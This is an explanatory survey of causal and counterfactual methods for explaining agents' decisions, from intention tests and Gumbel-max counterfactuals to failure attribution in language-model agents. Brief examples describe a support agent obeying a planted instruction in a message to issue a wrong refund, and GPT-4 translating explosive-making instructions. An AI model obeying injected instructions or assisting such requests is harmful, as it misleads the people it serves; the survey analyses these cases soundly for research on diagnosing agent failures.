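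A planner can pass this test by itself if it recalculates its policy whenever someone changes its model. Varying the transition probabilities in Nashed and colleagues' calculation model amounts to the same test, because it changes the predicted effects of the planner's actions and checks whether the planner would choose differently. Their feature model cannot provide this evidence because it holds the policy fixed.

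### Effects that an agent intends

Adaptation shows that a system acts for some purpose, but an action usually has many effects, and not all of them are intended. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define which effects an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

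Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He foresees the car's destruction but does not intend it, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

The same test identifies means as well as ends. If turning right also gave the parcel robot a fully charged battery, it would be worth 10 to the robot, more than the 9 it gets from turning left. The robot therefore intends to charge its battery.

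The full definition covers actions taken for several reasons at once. Someone might give to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax, where no single reason would be enough. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a set of outcomes to be intended together if no smaller set would make the alternative just as good. This condition excludes side effects such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

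Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends to cause an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome according to the agent's own model of the world. The converse is false, since Bob's decision also causes the loss of the car, which he does not intend. The definition depends on what the agent believes and values, which is hard to find out for a neural network, so they also offer a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that acts optimally after every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

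Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. An agent that in training had always found the coin at the end of the level kept running to the end even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin. However, both policies were fixed after training, and a fixed rule such as "go to any coin in sight" would produce the same change of course. The second agent could therefore pass this test and still fail the one that Kenton and colleagues propose.

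Tests on the language model GPT-4 show how the behavioural version can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. The intervention was meant to guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive, but it also changed the request.

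### Impossible states and missing variables

MeanRESP has a similar difficulty because it changes features independently of one another. In the grid robot's world, the map determines which squares offer repairs. One reported cause of the robot moving up is that it is on an ordinary square, since on a repair square it would have stopped for a repair. To test this, the algorithm evaluates a state in which the robot's position is the same but its square offers repairs, which is impossible on that map.

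A planner may have computed an action even for a state that cannot occur, so the result is still true of its policy. A neural network was probably never trained on such a state, so its response may be a poor guide to its normal behavior. Atrey and colleagues raised the same objection to blurred patches in saliency maps. An analyst could allow only states that can occur, but then the type of square would never vary independently of the location, and the analyst could not score the two separately.

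Fewer kinds of explanation are also possible for neural policies. A network trained by model-free reinforcement learning outputs actions without exposing rewards, transition probabilities or a model of future states that an analyst could change. Nashed and colleagues accept that such a network cannot be explained in these terms, although MeanRESP can still analyse its inputs. Retraining the network with different rewards would test a claim about its training, not about what the finished network calculated when it chose an action.

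## What the agent would have done otherwise

MeanRESP explains a single choice in a single state. In a longer run, a different choice would have led the agent into different states, where its later choices might also have been different. To work out what would have happened, an analyst needs a model of the whole run, including its chance events.

### Keeping the same luck

Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals has three steps:

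- Abduction: infer the background variables, or a probability distribution over them, from what happened.
- Action: intervene on the model, for example by setting an action to a different value.
- Prediction: run the changed model forward with the inferred background variables.

*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018) applies this procedure to agents by treating a decision process as an SCM. The next state is Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ), where Sₜ is the state, Aₜ the action and Uₜ all the randomness in step t.

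Suppose the parcel robot has to climb two ramps in a row, and gets stuck if it fails on either. Each ramp has a slipperiness Uₜ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A fast climb succeeds if Uₜ is below 0.8 and a slow one if it is below 0.9, so their success probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9. The robot took both ramps fast and got stuck on the second. Would it have delivered the parcel if it had taken both slowly?

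We infer from the run that U₁ was below 0.8 and U₂ was between 0.8 and 1. We then set both climbs to "slow". The first climb still succeeds, and the second succeeds if U₂ was below 0.9, so the answer is a probability of 0.5.

If we instead simulate two slow climbs with fresh noise, the parcel arrives with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is the answer to an interventional question, how often slow climbing works on these ramps. Some of the simulated robots slip on the first ramp, although it was good enough today for a fast climb, and most get up the second, although we know it was unusually slippery. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a simulation that skips proper abduction "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

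To find out what the robot would have done later in the run, we intervene only on its first action and let its policy choose the rest. If the policy is partly random, we also have to infer the random values it drew, unless the software recorded them.

### Same probabilities, different answers

The answer of 0.5 depends on the assumption that the same slipperiness affects fast and slow climbs. Suppose that fast climbs fail when a wheel loses its grip, slow climbs fail when the motor overheats, and the two problems are independent. The success rates are still 0.8 and 0.9, but we can't infer anything about a slow climb from a failed fast one, and the counterfactual probability is 0.81.

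An MDP's transition probabilities do not determine the counterfactual, as Nayebi's result and the causal hierarchy theorem would lead us to expect. Experiments that vary only the speed cannot distinguish between models that have the same transition probabilities but imply different counterfactuals. An engineer might be able to distinguish them by measuring wheel grip and motor temperature.

When there are only two outcomes, a common remedy is to assume monotonicity: an action that makes success more likely never turns a success into a failure. This gives 0.5 for the two ramps. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, looked for a similar condition for more than two outcomes. In their example, two actions lead to four possible states with these probabilities:

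| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| a′ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

One way to generate such outcomes is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draw a random point, and see which state's segment it falls in. Suppose the agent took a and reached state 2, so the point was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under a′, the same point gives state 3 if the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but state 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, even though both orders reproduce the table exactly.

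State 3 is a strange answer, because a′ makes state 3 less likely than a does and leaves state 2 just as likely. Oberst and Sontag rule it out with a condition they call counterfactual stability. When the observed outcome is i, a different action could have produced outcome j instead only if it multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. Here the factors are 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so only state 4 could have occurred instead of state 2.

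### The Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag then propose a particular SCM that meets this condition:

Sₜ₊₁ = the state j with the largest value of log P(j | Sₜ, Aₜ) + gⱼ

Each gⱼ is a random bonus for state j, calculated as −log(−log u) from a number u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. These bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, so each state j scores highest with probability exactly P(j | Sₜ, Aₜ). To compute a counterfactual, the analyst infers which bonuses could have produced the observed state, keeps them, and replaces the probabilities with those for the other action.

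This model can fit any set of transition probabilities, so no data can count against it. An analyst who uses it assumes both stability and this specific form of noise. For some software, the assumption is true. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) studies an agent built on a language model that picks its words by adding Gumbel noise in this way. Because that noise is known, the analyst can replay the agent with a different instruction and the same noise, and has to infer only the environment's noise.

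Oberst and Sontag used counterfactuals to find errors in a learned treatment policy for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They generated 1,000 patients with a simulator, hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes, and learned an MDP and a policy from the remaining data. Two standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the one used to treat the patients, although it was worse. A counterfactual evaluation with the Gumbel-max model gave a similarly high estimate overall, but it also produced an alternative history for each patient. In 10% of cases, the patient had died and the model predicted that the new policy would probably have saved them.

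One of these histories revealed the mistake. The new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the model predicted a quick discharge. The model had no glucose data, and had learned that patients usually go home when their other vital signs are normal and treatment stops. The counterfactual was wrong about the patient, but it accurately showed why the policy looked good in the learned model.

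### The best alternative within k changes

In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) search for the changes to a run that would have most improved its outcome. They let at most k actions differ from the recorded ones, so that the alternative stays close to what happened.

From the recorded run and the Gumbel-max model, they first calculate counterfactual transition probabilities P̃ₜ for each step. Let h(s, r, c) be the best expected reward over the last r steps, starting from state s with c changes still available. With a* for the recorded action at that step, h(s, r, c) is the larger of:

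- R(s, a*) + Σₛ′ P̃ₜ(s′ | s, a*) h(s′, r − 1, c), which keeps the recorded action;
- the highest value, over all other actions a, of R(s, a) + Σₛ′ P̃ₜ(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1), which uses up one change.

The program works backwards from the end of the run, as a planner does with the Bellman equation. It produces a policy rather than a fixed list of actions, because the inferred noise is still uncertain and the best next step depends on the state the alternative run reaches. In the two-ramp example with shared slipperiness, the best policy changes only the second climb, since the first succeeded.

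Tsirtsis and colleagues tried this on records of cognitive behavioural therapy from a clinical trial on depression, using data from 73 patients who had each attended between 10 and 20 weekly sessions. The state was the severity of the patient's symptoms, on a five-level scale, and the action was the theme the therapist chose for the session, from a list of 11. For most patients, changing up to three themes would have improved the total outcome only slightly, but for 20% the expected improvement was more than 3%. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that most of the therapists' choices were nearly optimal in retrospect.

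For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. The suggested changes were concentrated in a few sessions, starting when the patient began to get worse after a period of recovery. They mostly replaced cognitive restructuring, which works on patterns of thought, with behavioural activation, which works on behaviour. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible, because restructuring is very hard with severely depressed patients.

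Her opinion gives the recommendation some support, but the numbers rest on strong assumptions. A therapist knows much more about a patient than a severity score shows. If a bereavement made the therapist choose a certain theme and also made the depression worse, the model would wrongly count the worsening as an effect of the theme, just as the operators' log led to the wrong answer about the dry ramp. Tsirtsis and colleagues stress that the explanations depend on their choice of SCM, and they did not test the explanations on therapists. The method explains an outcome by the actions that led to it, but it does not explain why the therapist, or an artificial agent in the same position, chose those actions.

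### Bounds over all compatible models

Instead of choosing one SCM, an analyst can calculate the range of answers that all compatible SCMs allow. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, give formulas for this. Let p be the probability of what happened, given the action taken, and let q be the probability of the outcome we are asking about, given the alternative action. With no further assumptions, the counterfactual probability lies between

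max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, q / p)

On the first ramp, the fast climb succeeded, which had probability p = 0.8. A slow climb succeeds with probability q = 0.9, so the probability that it would have succeeded there is between 0.875 and 1. On the second ramp, the fast climb failed, which had probability p = 0.2, so the probability that a slow climb would have succeeded is between 0.5 and 1. The probability that two slow climbs would have delivered the parcel is therefore between 0.44 and 1.

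Such ranges quickly become too wide to be useful in long runs, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability. Under the other, which they call counterfactual monotonicity, the observed outcome cannot become less likely in the counterfactual world, and an outcome that was possible but did not occur cannot become more likely. The Gumbel-max model can violate monotonicity. In one of their examples, it raises the probability of a state from 0.6 to 0.65, although the agent could have reached that state in the actual run and did not.

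For the two ramps, these assumptions narrow the range to between 0.5 and 0.9. The Gumbel-max model gives exactly 0.5 because it satisfies stability for every outcome that might have occurred, while Lally and colleagues require stability only for the outcome that did occur.

How much the choice of model matters depends on the environment. In a grid world, the ranges had an average width of 0.08 when moves were fairly reliable and 0.55 when they were much less reliable. Lally and colleagues also looked for alternative policies that would do well even under the least favourable compatible model. In Frozen Lake, a small game about crossing ice, these policies had an average worst-case value of 37.3, compared with 2.6 for policies chosen with the Gumbel-max model. Their method optimizes the worst case, so it should do better on this measure, but the size of the gap shows that advice based on one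 assumed model can be poor if another is true.

The transition probabilities are usually estimates. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, start from a confidence interval for each probability and look for the fewest action changes that would raise the expected reward to a chosen level under every compatible model. In one grid-world run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire on most paths, but none of those paths would have reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% of paths would have reached it. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed.

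Lally and colleagues compare these minimal sets to actual causes. Finding an actual cause under Halpern's definition requires knowing the structural causal model and the exact noise values. Their version requires only that the change would have improved the outcome on average under every compatible model.

### Sampling futures for a self-driving car

Traffic is harder to model in this way, because each driver reacts to the others. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid drawing a causal graph altogether. Their system, CEMA, explains the decisions of a self-driving car whose planner predicts where other vehicles are going and simulates possible futures. It works as follows:

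1. Rewind the recorded drive to a point before the action in question.
2. Simulate 100 futures from there, drawing the other vehicles' goals and routes at random from the planner's predictions. A small adjustment gives even unlikely behaviour a chance to occur.
3. Note in each future whether the car takes the action, what rewards it collects, and what the other vehicles do.
4. To find the purpose of the action, compare the average rewards in futures with and without it.
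5. To find causes in the other vehicles' behaviour, fit a logistic regression that predicts the action from features such as "vehicle 1 is slower than us", and rank the features by their weights.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four driving scenarios. In one, a vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn right, and the car changes lanes. CEMA explains that changing lanes will reduce the time to the goal because the other vehicle will be slower. In the others, the car turns at a junction, enters a roundabout or merges into a queue without waiting, because another vehicle's behaviour shows that it is safe to do so. The causes CEMA identified agreed with experts' explanations in all four scenarios, even when the researchers added many more vehicles, up to 20 in the lane-change scenario. The experts were the planner's developers, two of whom also worked on CEMA.

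To compare CEMA's explanations with human ones, Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to describe the car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale, and half of these raters saw CEMA's explanations in bold. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, which Gyevnar and colleagues report as not significant (p = 0.21). When CEMA's explanations were not in bold, the human ones scored 0.22 points lower, a significant difference. People who had just read explanations also reported slightly more trust in self-driving cars. The ratings and trust reports do not measure whether the explanations were true.

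CEMA rewinds and samples, but it never sets a suspected cause to a different value. Because the simulator draws the other vehicles' goals at random, a link between one of those goals and the lane change probably does reflect an effect within the simulation. This is less certain for the features in the regression. A vehicle that plans to turn right will both move to the right and slow down, and the regression may give weight to either, regardless of which one the car responds to. Some features also describe what other vehicles do during or after the lane change. Those actions cannot have caused it, although the planner's prediction of them may have.

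The comparison of rewards has a similar weakness. Gyevnar and colleagues model it on the average treatment effect in a randomized trial, but in a trial the experimenter assigns the treatment, whereas here the planner chooses when to change lanes. Suppose that it does so only in futures where the vehicle ahead slows down. In those futures, the trip takes 32 seconds with a lane change and would take 40 without one. In all other futures, it takes 30. Comparing the averages of 32 and 30 seconds makes changing lanes appear to add two seconds to the trip, when it actually saves eight. The error would be avoided by comparing each future after a lane change with the same future when the car is forced to stay in its lane.

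### Questioning a simulator

AXIS, a later system from the same group, does force such changes (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*). Its language model investigates a user's question by giving a driving simulator four kinds of instruction. "Remove" takes a vehicle out from the start, "add" puts one in, "whatif" makes a vehicle carry out a given manoeuvre at a given time, and "what" looks up what a vehicle was doing. The language model drafts an explanation after each result and writes a final one after at most ten rounds.

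In the published example, a user asks why vehicle 0 changed lanes. When the language model removes vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stays in its lane, so vehicle 1 passes the but-for test in the simulator. Forcing vehicle 0 to stay in its lane makes safety and efficiency worse, which shows what the lane change achieved. The language model also concludes that vehicle 2 had no influence, but it only looked up that vehicle 2 was giving way, and this observation does not support the conclusion. AXIS therefore intervenes on a cause only when the language model selects that intervention, and the final text may mix tested claims with untested ones.

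AXIS tests each change by simulating it once, without inferring the noise of the original run. If the simulator is partly random, a difference between the two runs may be due to chance. Removing a vehicle also removes its effects on everyone else, so the test does not show which aspect of its behaviour mattered.

Gyevnár and colleagues ran AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios, with up to three questions for each. As a baseline, they gave the same language models the record of the drive without access to the simulator. The table gives the baseline score first and the score with AXIS second:

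| Language model | Correctness (1 to 5) | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations. It compared each one with an expert's, and also predicted the vehicle's goal and next action from the explanation being judged. Without any explanation, it predicted 56% of the goals and 53% of the actions correctly. The percentages in the table have standard errors of about 10 points, so most of the differences for individual models could be due to chance.

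The comparison is also tilted towards AXIS. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues used the AXIS draft that the judge had rated highest across all rounds, while the baseline had only one attempt. The consistent gains in correctness suggest that access to the simulator helps, but the real effect is probably smaller than the one in the table.

AXIS did worst where the cause was unusual. In two scenarios another vehicle behaved irrationally, and in three a building or another obstacle hid a vehicle from view. The language models mostly ignored the irrational behaviour and never tried making a vehicle behave irrationally. They also failed to identify the hidden vehicles as causes, although their instructions mentioned that some vehicles might be hidden. Déletang and colleagues saw choosing what to change as the main difficulty. Automating that choice works for ordinary traffic, but not yet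 for the cases an accident investigator would care about most.

### Do people need exact counterfactuals?

The designers of CEMA can reply that people do not infer exact background conditions when they explain events. CEMA is based on Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people imagine alternatives close to what happened and pick the causes that correlate with the outcome across them. *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) similarly argues that counterfactuals must be plausible and meaningful to the person who reads them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) presents a method that displays the result of an alternative action beside the agent's own path. Users can infer the agent's preferences from the comparison, though the paper does not claim to answer "why?" directly.

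This is a good argument about which causes to mention. Fresh simulations suit a passenger who wants to know what the car tends to do in similar traffic. But the psychological theory describes how people select causes, and a feature does not become a cause because people would select it. Someone investigating a crash also needs to know about that particular crash. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) defines the counterfactual for driving as the outcome of a different action in the same realized world, and infers what that world was like from what happened afterwards. It keeps the other vehicles' movements exactly as they were. If those vehicles would have reacted to the car's different action, it would be better to hold their drivers' background variables fixed and let their movements change.

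Plausibility can also mean that the agent could have reached the alternative. The explanation that a car would not have crashed had it been in the left lane is implausible in this sense if another vehicle was occupying that lane. *ACTER* (2024) searches the agent's past decisions for a sequence of actions it could have taken to avoid the failure.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) says that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. CEMA and AXIS deal with traffic, but the traffic is simulated and the agent is a planner. The therapy records concern human decisions.

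Gajcin and colleagues tested four methods on a simulated bike-sharing system, in which an agent moves bikes between five stations and each state has 38 features. The methods look for a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently. One of them searches for different past actions that would have led to such a state. All four methods found one for 99 of the 100 states tested. One method uses a neural network to generate alternative states directly. After many hours of training, it took less than a millisecond per state, but 18% of its states were implausible by the researchers' criteria, which exclude, for example, a station holding more bikes than it has room for. The other three search through states the agent can reach. They produced no implausible states, but took 35 to 191 seconds per explanation.

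## Which step or agent caused a failure

An agent built on a language model may search the web, read files and write messages for a hundred steps before it gives a wrong answer, and several agents often share the work. Developers often have the complete record of one such run and want to know which decision to fix. Researchers call the task of finding that decision "failure attribution".

### Reading the log

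*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, which contains 184 failures of systems of cooperating agents. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest step at which replacing a mistake with a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. This is a but-for test, though nobody carried out the replacements. Three experts read the logs, for about 84 hours in total, and agreed on an agent and a step for each failure.

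When the language model GPT-4o read each log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, it identified the right step 14.2% of the time, averaged over two types of system, with and without the correct answer to the task. Random guessing would score 11.6%. When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, it identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 8.7%.

Newer models do better. *DeFA* (2026) reports that three more recent models scored 22% to 27% on Who&When with the step-by-step method. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that, with the whole-log method, GPT-5.5 named the right step 45.2% of the time, and repeated runs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%.

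Uncertain labels make these scores harder to interpret. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the labels of 14 uncertain. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In seven, the researchers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

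A method may also score well with little understanding of the failure. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a simple classifier that used word frequencies in the current turn found the labelled turn in 82 of 163 failures, the same number as GPT-4.1. Always guessing the fourth turn was right in 42 of them.

One remedy is to create failures with a known cause. According to *ReCast* (2026), a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, was built by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the 12,326 runs that then failed. Its labels for the cause of each failure therefore come from interventions, although the inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own.

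### Drawing one decision again

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tests steps by experiment. The program treats a run as a structural causal model. At step k, the language model draws an action aₖ from the state sₖ, which contains its instructions, its tools and the conversation so far. The environment returns an observation oₖ, and at the end of the run a function scores the outcome. The program can intervene on a step in five ways:

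- draw the action again from the same model;
- force a particular action;
- replace the observation;
- edit the conversation history;
- use a different model from that step onwards.

The program then has the agent continue to the end several times and measures how often the outcome is bad. Each continuation uses fresh randomness, so the measured frequency is an interventional quantity, not a counterfactual one.

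To find the cause of a failure, the program resamples the action at each step, one step at a time. Consider a customer-support agent that looks up an order, reads a message containing a planted instruction to give a refund, decides to refund, and writes a confirmation. Suppose it wrongly decides to refund in 30% of runs, and its other steps don't affect the refund.

| Action drawn again | Wrong refunds in the new runs | Change from the actual run |
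|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 30% | −70 points |
| Deciding to refund | 30% | −70 points |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision because rerunning it also reruns every later step, including the decision. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. Here that is the decision to refund, the last point at which another draw could still have prevented the bad outcome.

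This rule also has weaknesses. If the agent always obeys the planted instruction, resampling its decision changes nothing, so no step gets the blame. An analyst would have to force a different action instead. Which step gets the blame can also depend on the number of repetitions. If a final check catches the error in 2% of runs, a small experiment will miss the check's effect, but a large enough one will detect it, and the blame will move from the decision to the check.

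### Two mistakes that cause a failure together

The latest-step rule is also unsuitable for a failure that needs two mistakes. Suppose the outcome is bad only if steps 1 and 2 both go wrong, and each independently goes wrong with probability q = 0.3. In the recorded run, both did. Redrawing step 1 also redraws step 2, so the probability of a bad outcome falls from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Redrawing only step 2 lowers it from 1 to 0.3. The two effects are 0.91 and 0.7, which add up to more than the total possible reduction of 0.91. The rule assigns the blame to step 2 alone.

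Shapley values divide the credit without counting any of it twice. Let v(S) be the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in the set S keep their recorded actions and the program draws all others again:

- v(neither step) = 0.09
- v(step 1) = v(step 2) = 0.3
- v(both steps) = 1

Fixing step 1 first raises the probability of success by 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, and fixing it after step 2 raises it by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 0.455, and step 2 has the same value by symmetry. Together they account for 0.91, or 1 − q². The responsibility score would give each step a 1, because correcting either one would have prevented the failure.

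Shah's program estimates these values by random sampling. In a test with these probabilities and an irrelevant third step, it produced 0.44, 0.45 and approximately 0, with a sum of 0.909. In another test, the latest-step rule correctly found the one decisive step out of three. Both tests used small synthetic models whose causal structure Shah specified, so they check the arithmetic but not how well the method works on real agents.

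To calculate a Shapley value on a real run, the program must sometimes keep a later action while redrawing an earlier one. If the support agent now looks up a different order, the recorded refund may no longer make sense.

### Editing a step to repair the run

Another approach is to correct a step and see whether the run then succeeds. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose three small corrections for each step of a failed run. If any of them turns the failure into a success, the method labels that step causally responsible. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%).

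| Benchmark | Task | Failures repaired | Method of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 173 of 330 (52.4%) | Prediction by a language model |
| MBPP | Python programming | 201 of 488 (41.2%) | Running the code |
| SealQA Hard | Questions that need web searches | 32 of 146 (21.9%) | Prediction by a language model |
| MedBrowseComp | Medical questions that need web searches | 149 of 335 (44.5%) | Prediction by a language model |

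The system ran the corrected version only on the programming benchmark. (One passage in the appendix includes GSM8K as well, but this contradicts the main text and the description of that experiment.) For nearly two thirds of the 555 repairs, the evidence is therefore a model's prediction that the run would have succeeded. In a manual audit of 30 repairs from each of the web-search benchmarks, the model's verdict was right in 91% of the clear cases for SealQA Hard and 86% for MedBrowseComp.

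The programming results have problems too. The paper lists 523 passes and 488 failures on 947 problems, which is impossible if each problem counts once. A simpler method, which has the model criticize and rewrite its whole answer, repaired 80.3% of its failures on this benchmark without locating a cause, but it made larger edits.

The prompt that asks for corrections also contains the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the success rate of the proposed corrections fell by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard and 6 on MedBrowseComp, but rose by 6 on the programming tasks. Some of the web-search corrections may therefore have worked because they revealed the answer.

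Bonagiri and colleagues do not know which steps caused the failures. They report that between 68% and 84% of the steps they identified were correct, but they count a step as correct if some edit to it makes the run succeed. The program used the same condition to select the steps, so these percentages are not independent evidence that the steps caused the failures.

DoVer, a system built by Ma and colleagues, tests guesses about which step caused a failure by running the agents again. It divides a log into attempts, starting a new one wherever the agents made a new plan, and guesses which step went wrong in each. It then restores the system to that step, rewrites the plan or an instruction, and runs the agents from there three times. The guess counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents mostly follow the new instruction but still fail and make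 little progress.

| Result of the test | Attempts at Who&When tasks from GAIA | Attempts at easier GAIA tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | 16 | 22 |
| Partially validated | 5 | 8 |
| Refuted | 21 | 15 |
| Inconclusive | 57 | 18 |

GAIA is a set of questions for AI assistants. In one refuted case, DoVer's hypothesis was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a file, so DoVer instructed it to open that file. The agent already had the file open, and the run failed again. Many cases were inconclusive because the agents could not follow the new instruction. For example, one agent had no command for jumping to the bottom of a page. After Ma and colleagues added that command and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three of the inconclusive cases.

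DoVer's tests provide stronger evidence than a predicted outcome, and they can count against a diagnosis. But a step may still contain a mistake even if the test refutes the diagnosis that blamed it. If two errors would each have ruined the run, it still fails when only one is corrected, just as a robot with a charged battery still returns to base if its path is also blocked.

### A rescue is weak evidence of fault

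A run may also succeed after an edit for reasons unrelated to the edited step. The simplest is chance, since an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured this on 62 failures from a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. For each failure, 13 language models each read the log and proposed replacing the action at one step. Canale and Soulis restored the run to that step and let the original agent continue five times after the replacement and, as a placebo, five times after its own original action.

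The chosen failures had seemed stable. Only 3.5% of continuations succeeded when the original action was replayed just before the first irreversible step, such as a refund or an email, compared with 27.7% when it was replayed at a randomly chosen step. If every unedited continuation had a 27.7% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed with probability 1 − 0.723³, or about 0.62. A program that tested every step and blamed any step with at least one success in three tries would then blame most of the harmless steps.

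This problem is smaller at steps that a model has flagged as suspicious. At these steps, the placebo succeeded only about 2% to 12% of the time, depending on the model. DoVer edits only suspected steps and requires two successes out of three, so its results should be due to chance less often. However, it compares the new runs with the original failure instead of with unedited reruns.

Canale and Soulis score each model by the success rate after its replacement minus the success rate of the placebo. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points, but no difference between any two models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Agreement about where a run went wrong is a poor substitute for testing a repair. GPT-6 Astra picked the other models' most common choice of step in 87% of cases, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth at repairing the runs.

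A rescue that beats the placebo does not necessarily identify a unique cause. In one failed run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the automatic check found only one fault, a missing or incomplete email. When nine models rewrote the email at step 43, four or five of the five continuations succeeded, compared with one for the placebo. Three other models made the agent look up an order at step 34. Two of them chose the same order, and three of the five continuations succeeded. The third chose a different order, and only one succeeded. None succeeded with the placebo at that step. With so few runs, even three successes against none is weak evidence. If the effect is real, the definition used in Who&When, which picks the earliest decisive error, would select step 34 over the email.

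Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, found many such cases in conversations where users reveal a task bit by bit. They took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced the model's earlier replies, one at a time, with the word "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's messages. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, and in two thirds of those, several did. In a smaller test that compared replacements with unedited replays, 57 of 219 replacements improved the result and 35 made it worse. The effects were also unstable, since only 43 of 60 of the largest went in the same direction every time when Li and colleagues repeated them twice.

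Finally, an edit can supply help that the agent had no duty to seek. Suppose a dispatcher gives the parcel robot the wrong address. If we edit the run so that the robot phones the customer before setting off, the parcel arrives, so the missing call passes the but-for test. But most people would blame the dispatcher unless the robot was supposed to check addresses. To call a step a fault, we need a standard for what the agent should have done, and repeating the run cannot provide one.

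A successful edit supports the narrower claim that making this change at this point makes this agent more likely to succeed, which is often what a developer needs to know.

### Restoring the run

Even this claim depends on restoring the run correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using a scripted agent whose tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored them from copies identical to the originals. The restored runs differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The copies did not record how far the program had got through its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that position as well, all 24 runs matched.

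Runs restored from the same copy agreed with one another every time, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. The task's final score was the same throughout, and nobody has yet measured whether such differences change the behaviour of agents that use language models. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that there is no published measurement of how closely restored runs match the originals for DoVer, CausalFlow or Causal Agent Replay. The output of commercial language models can also vary, even at settings meant to remove randomness.

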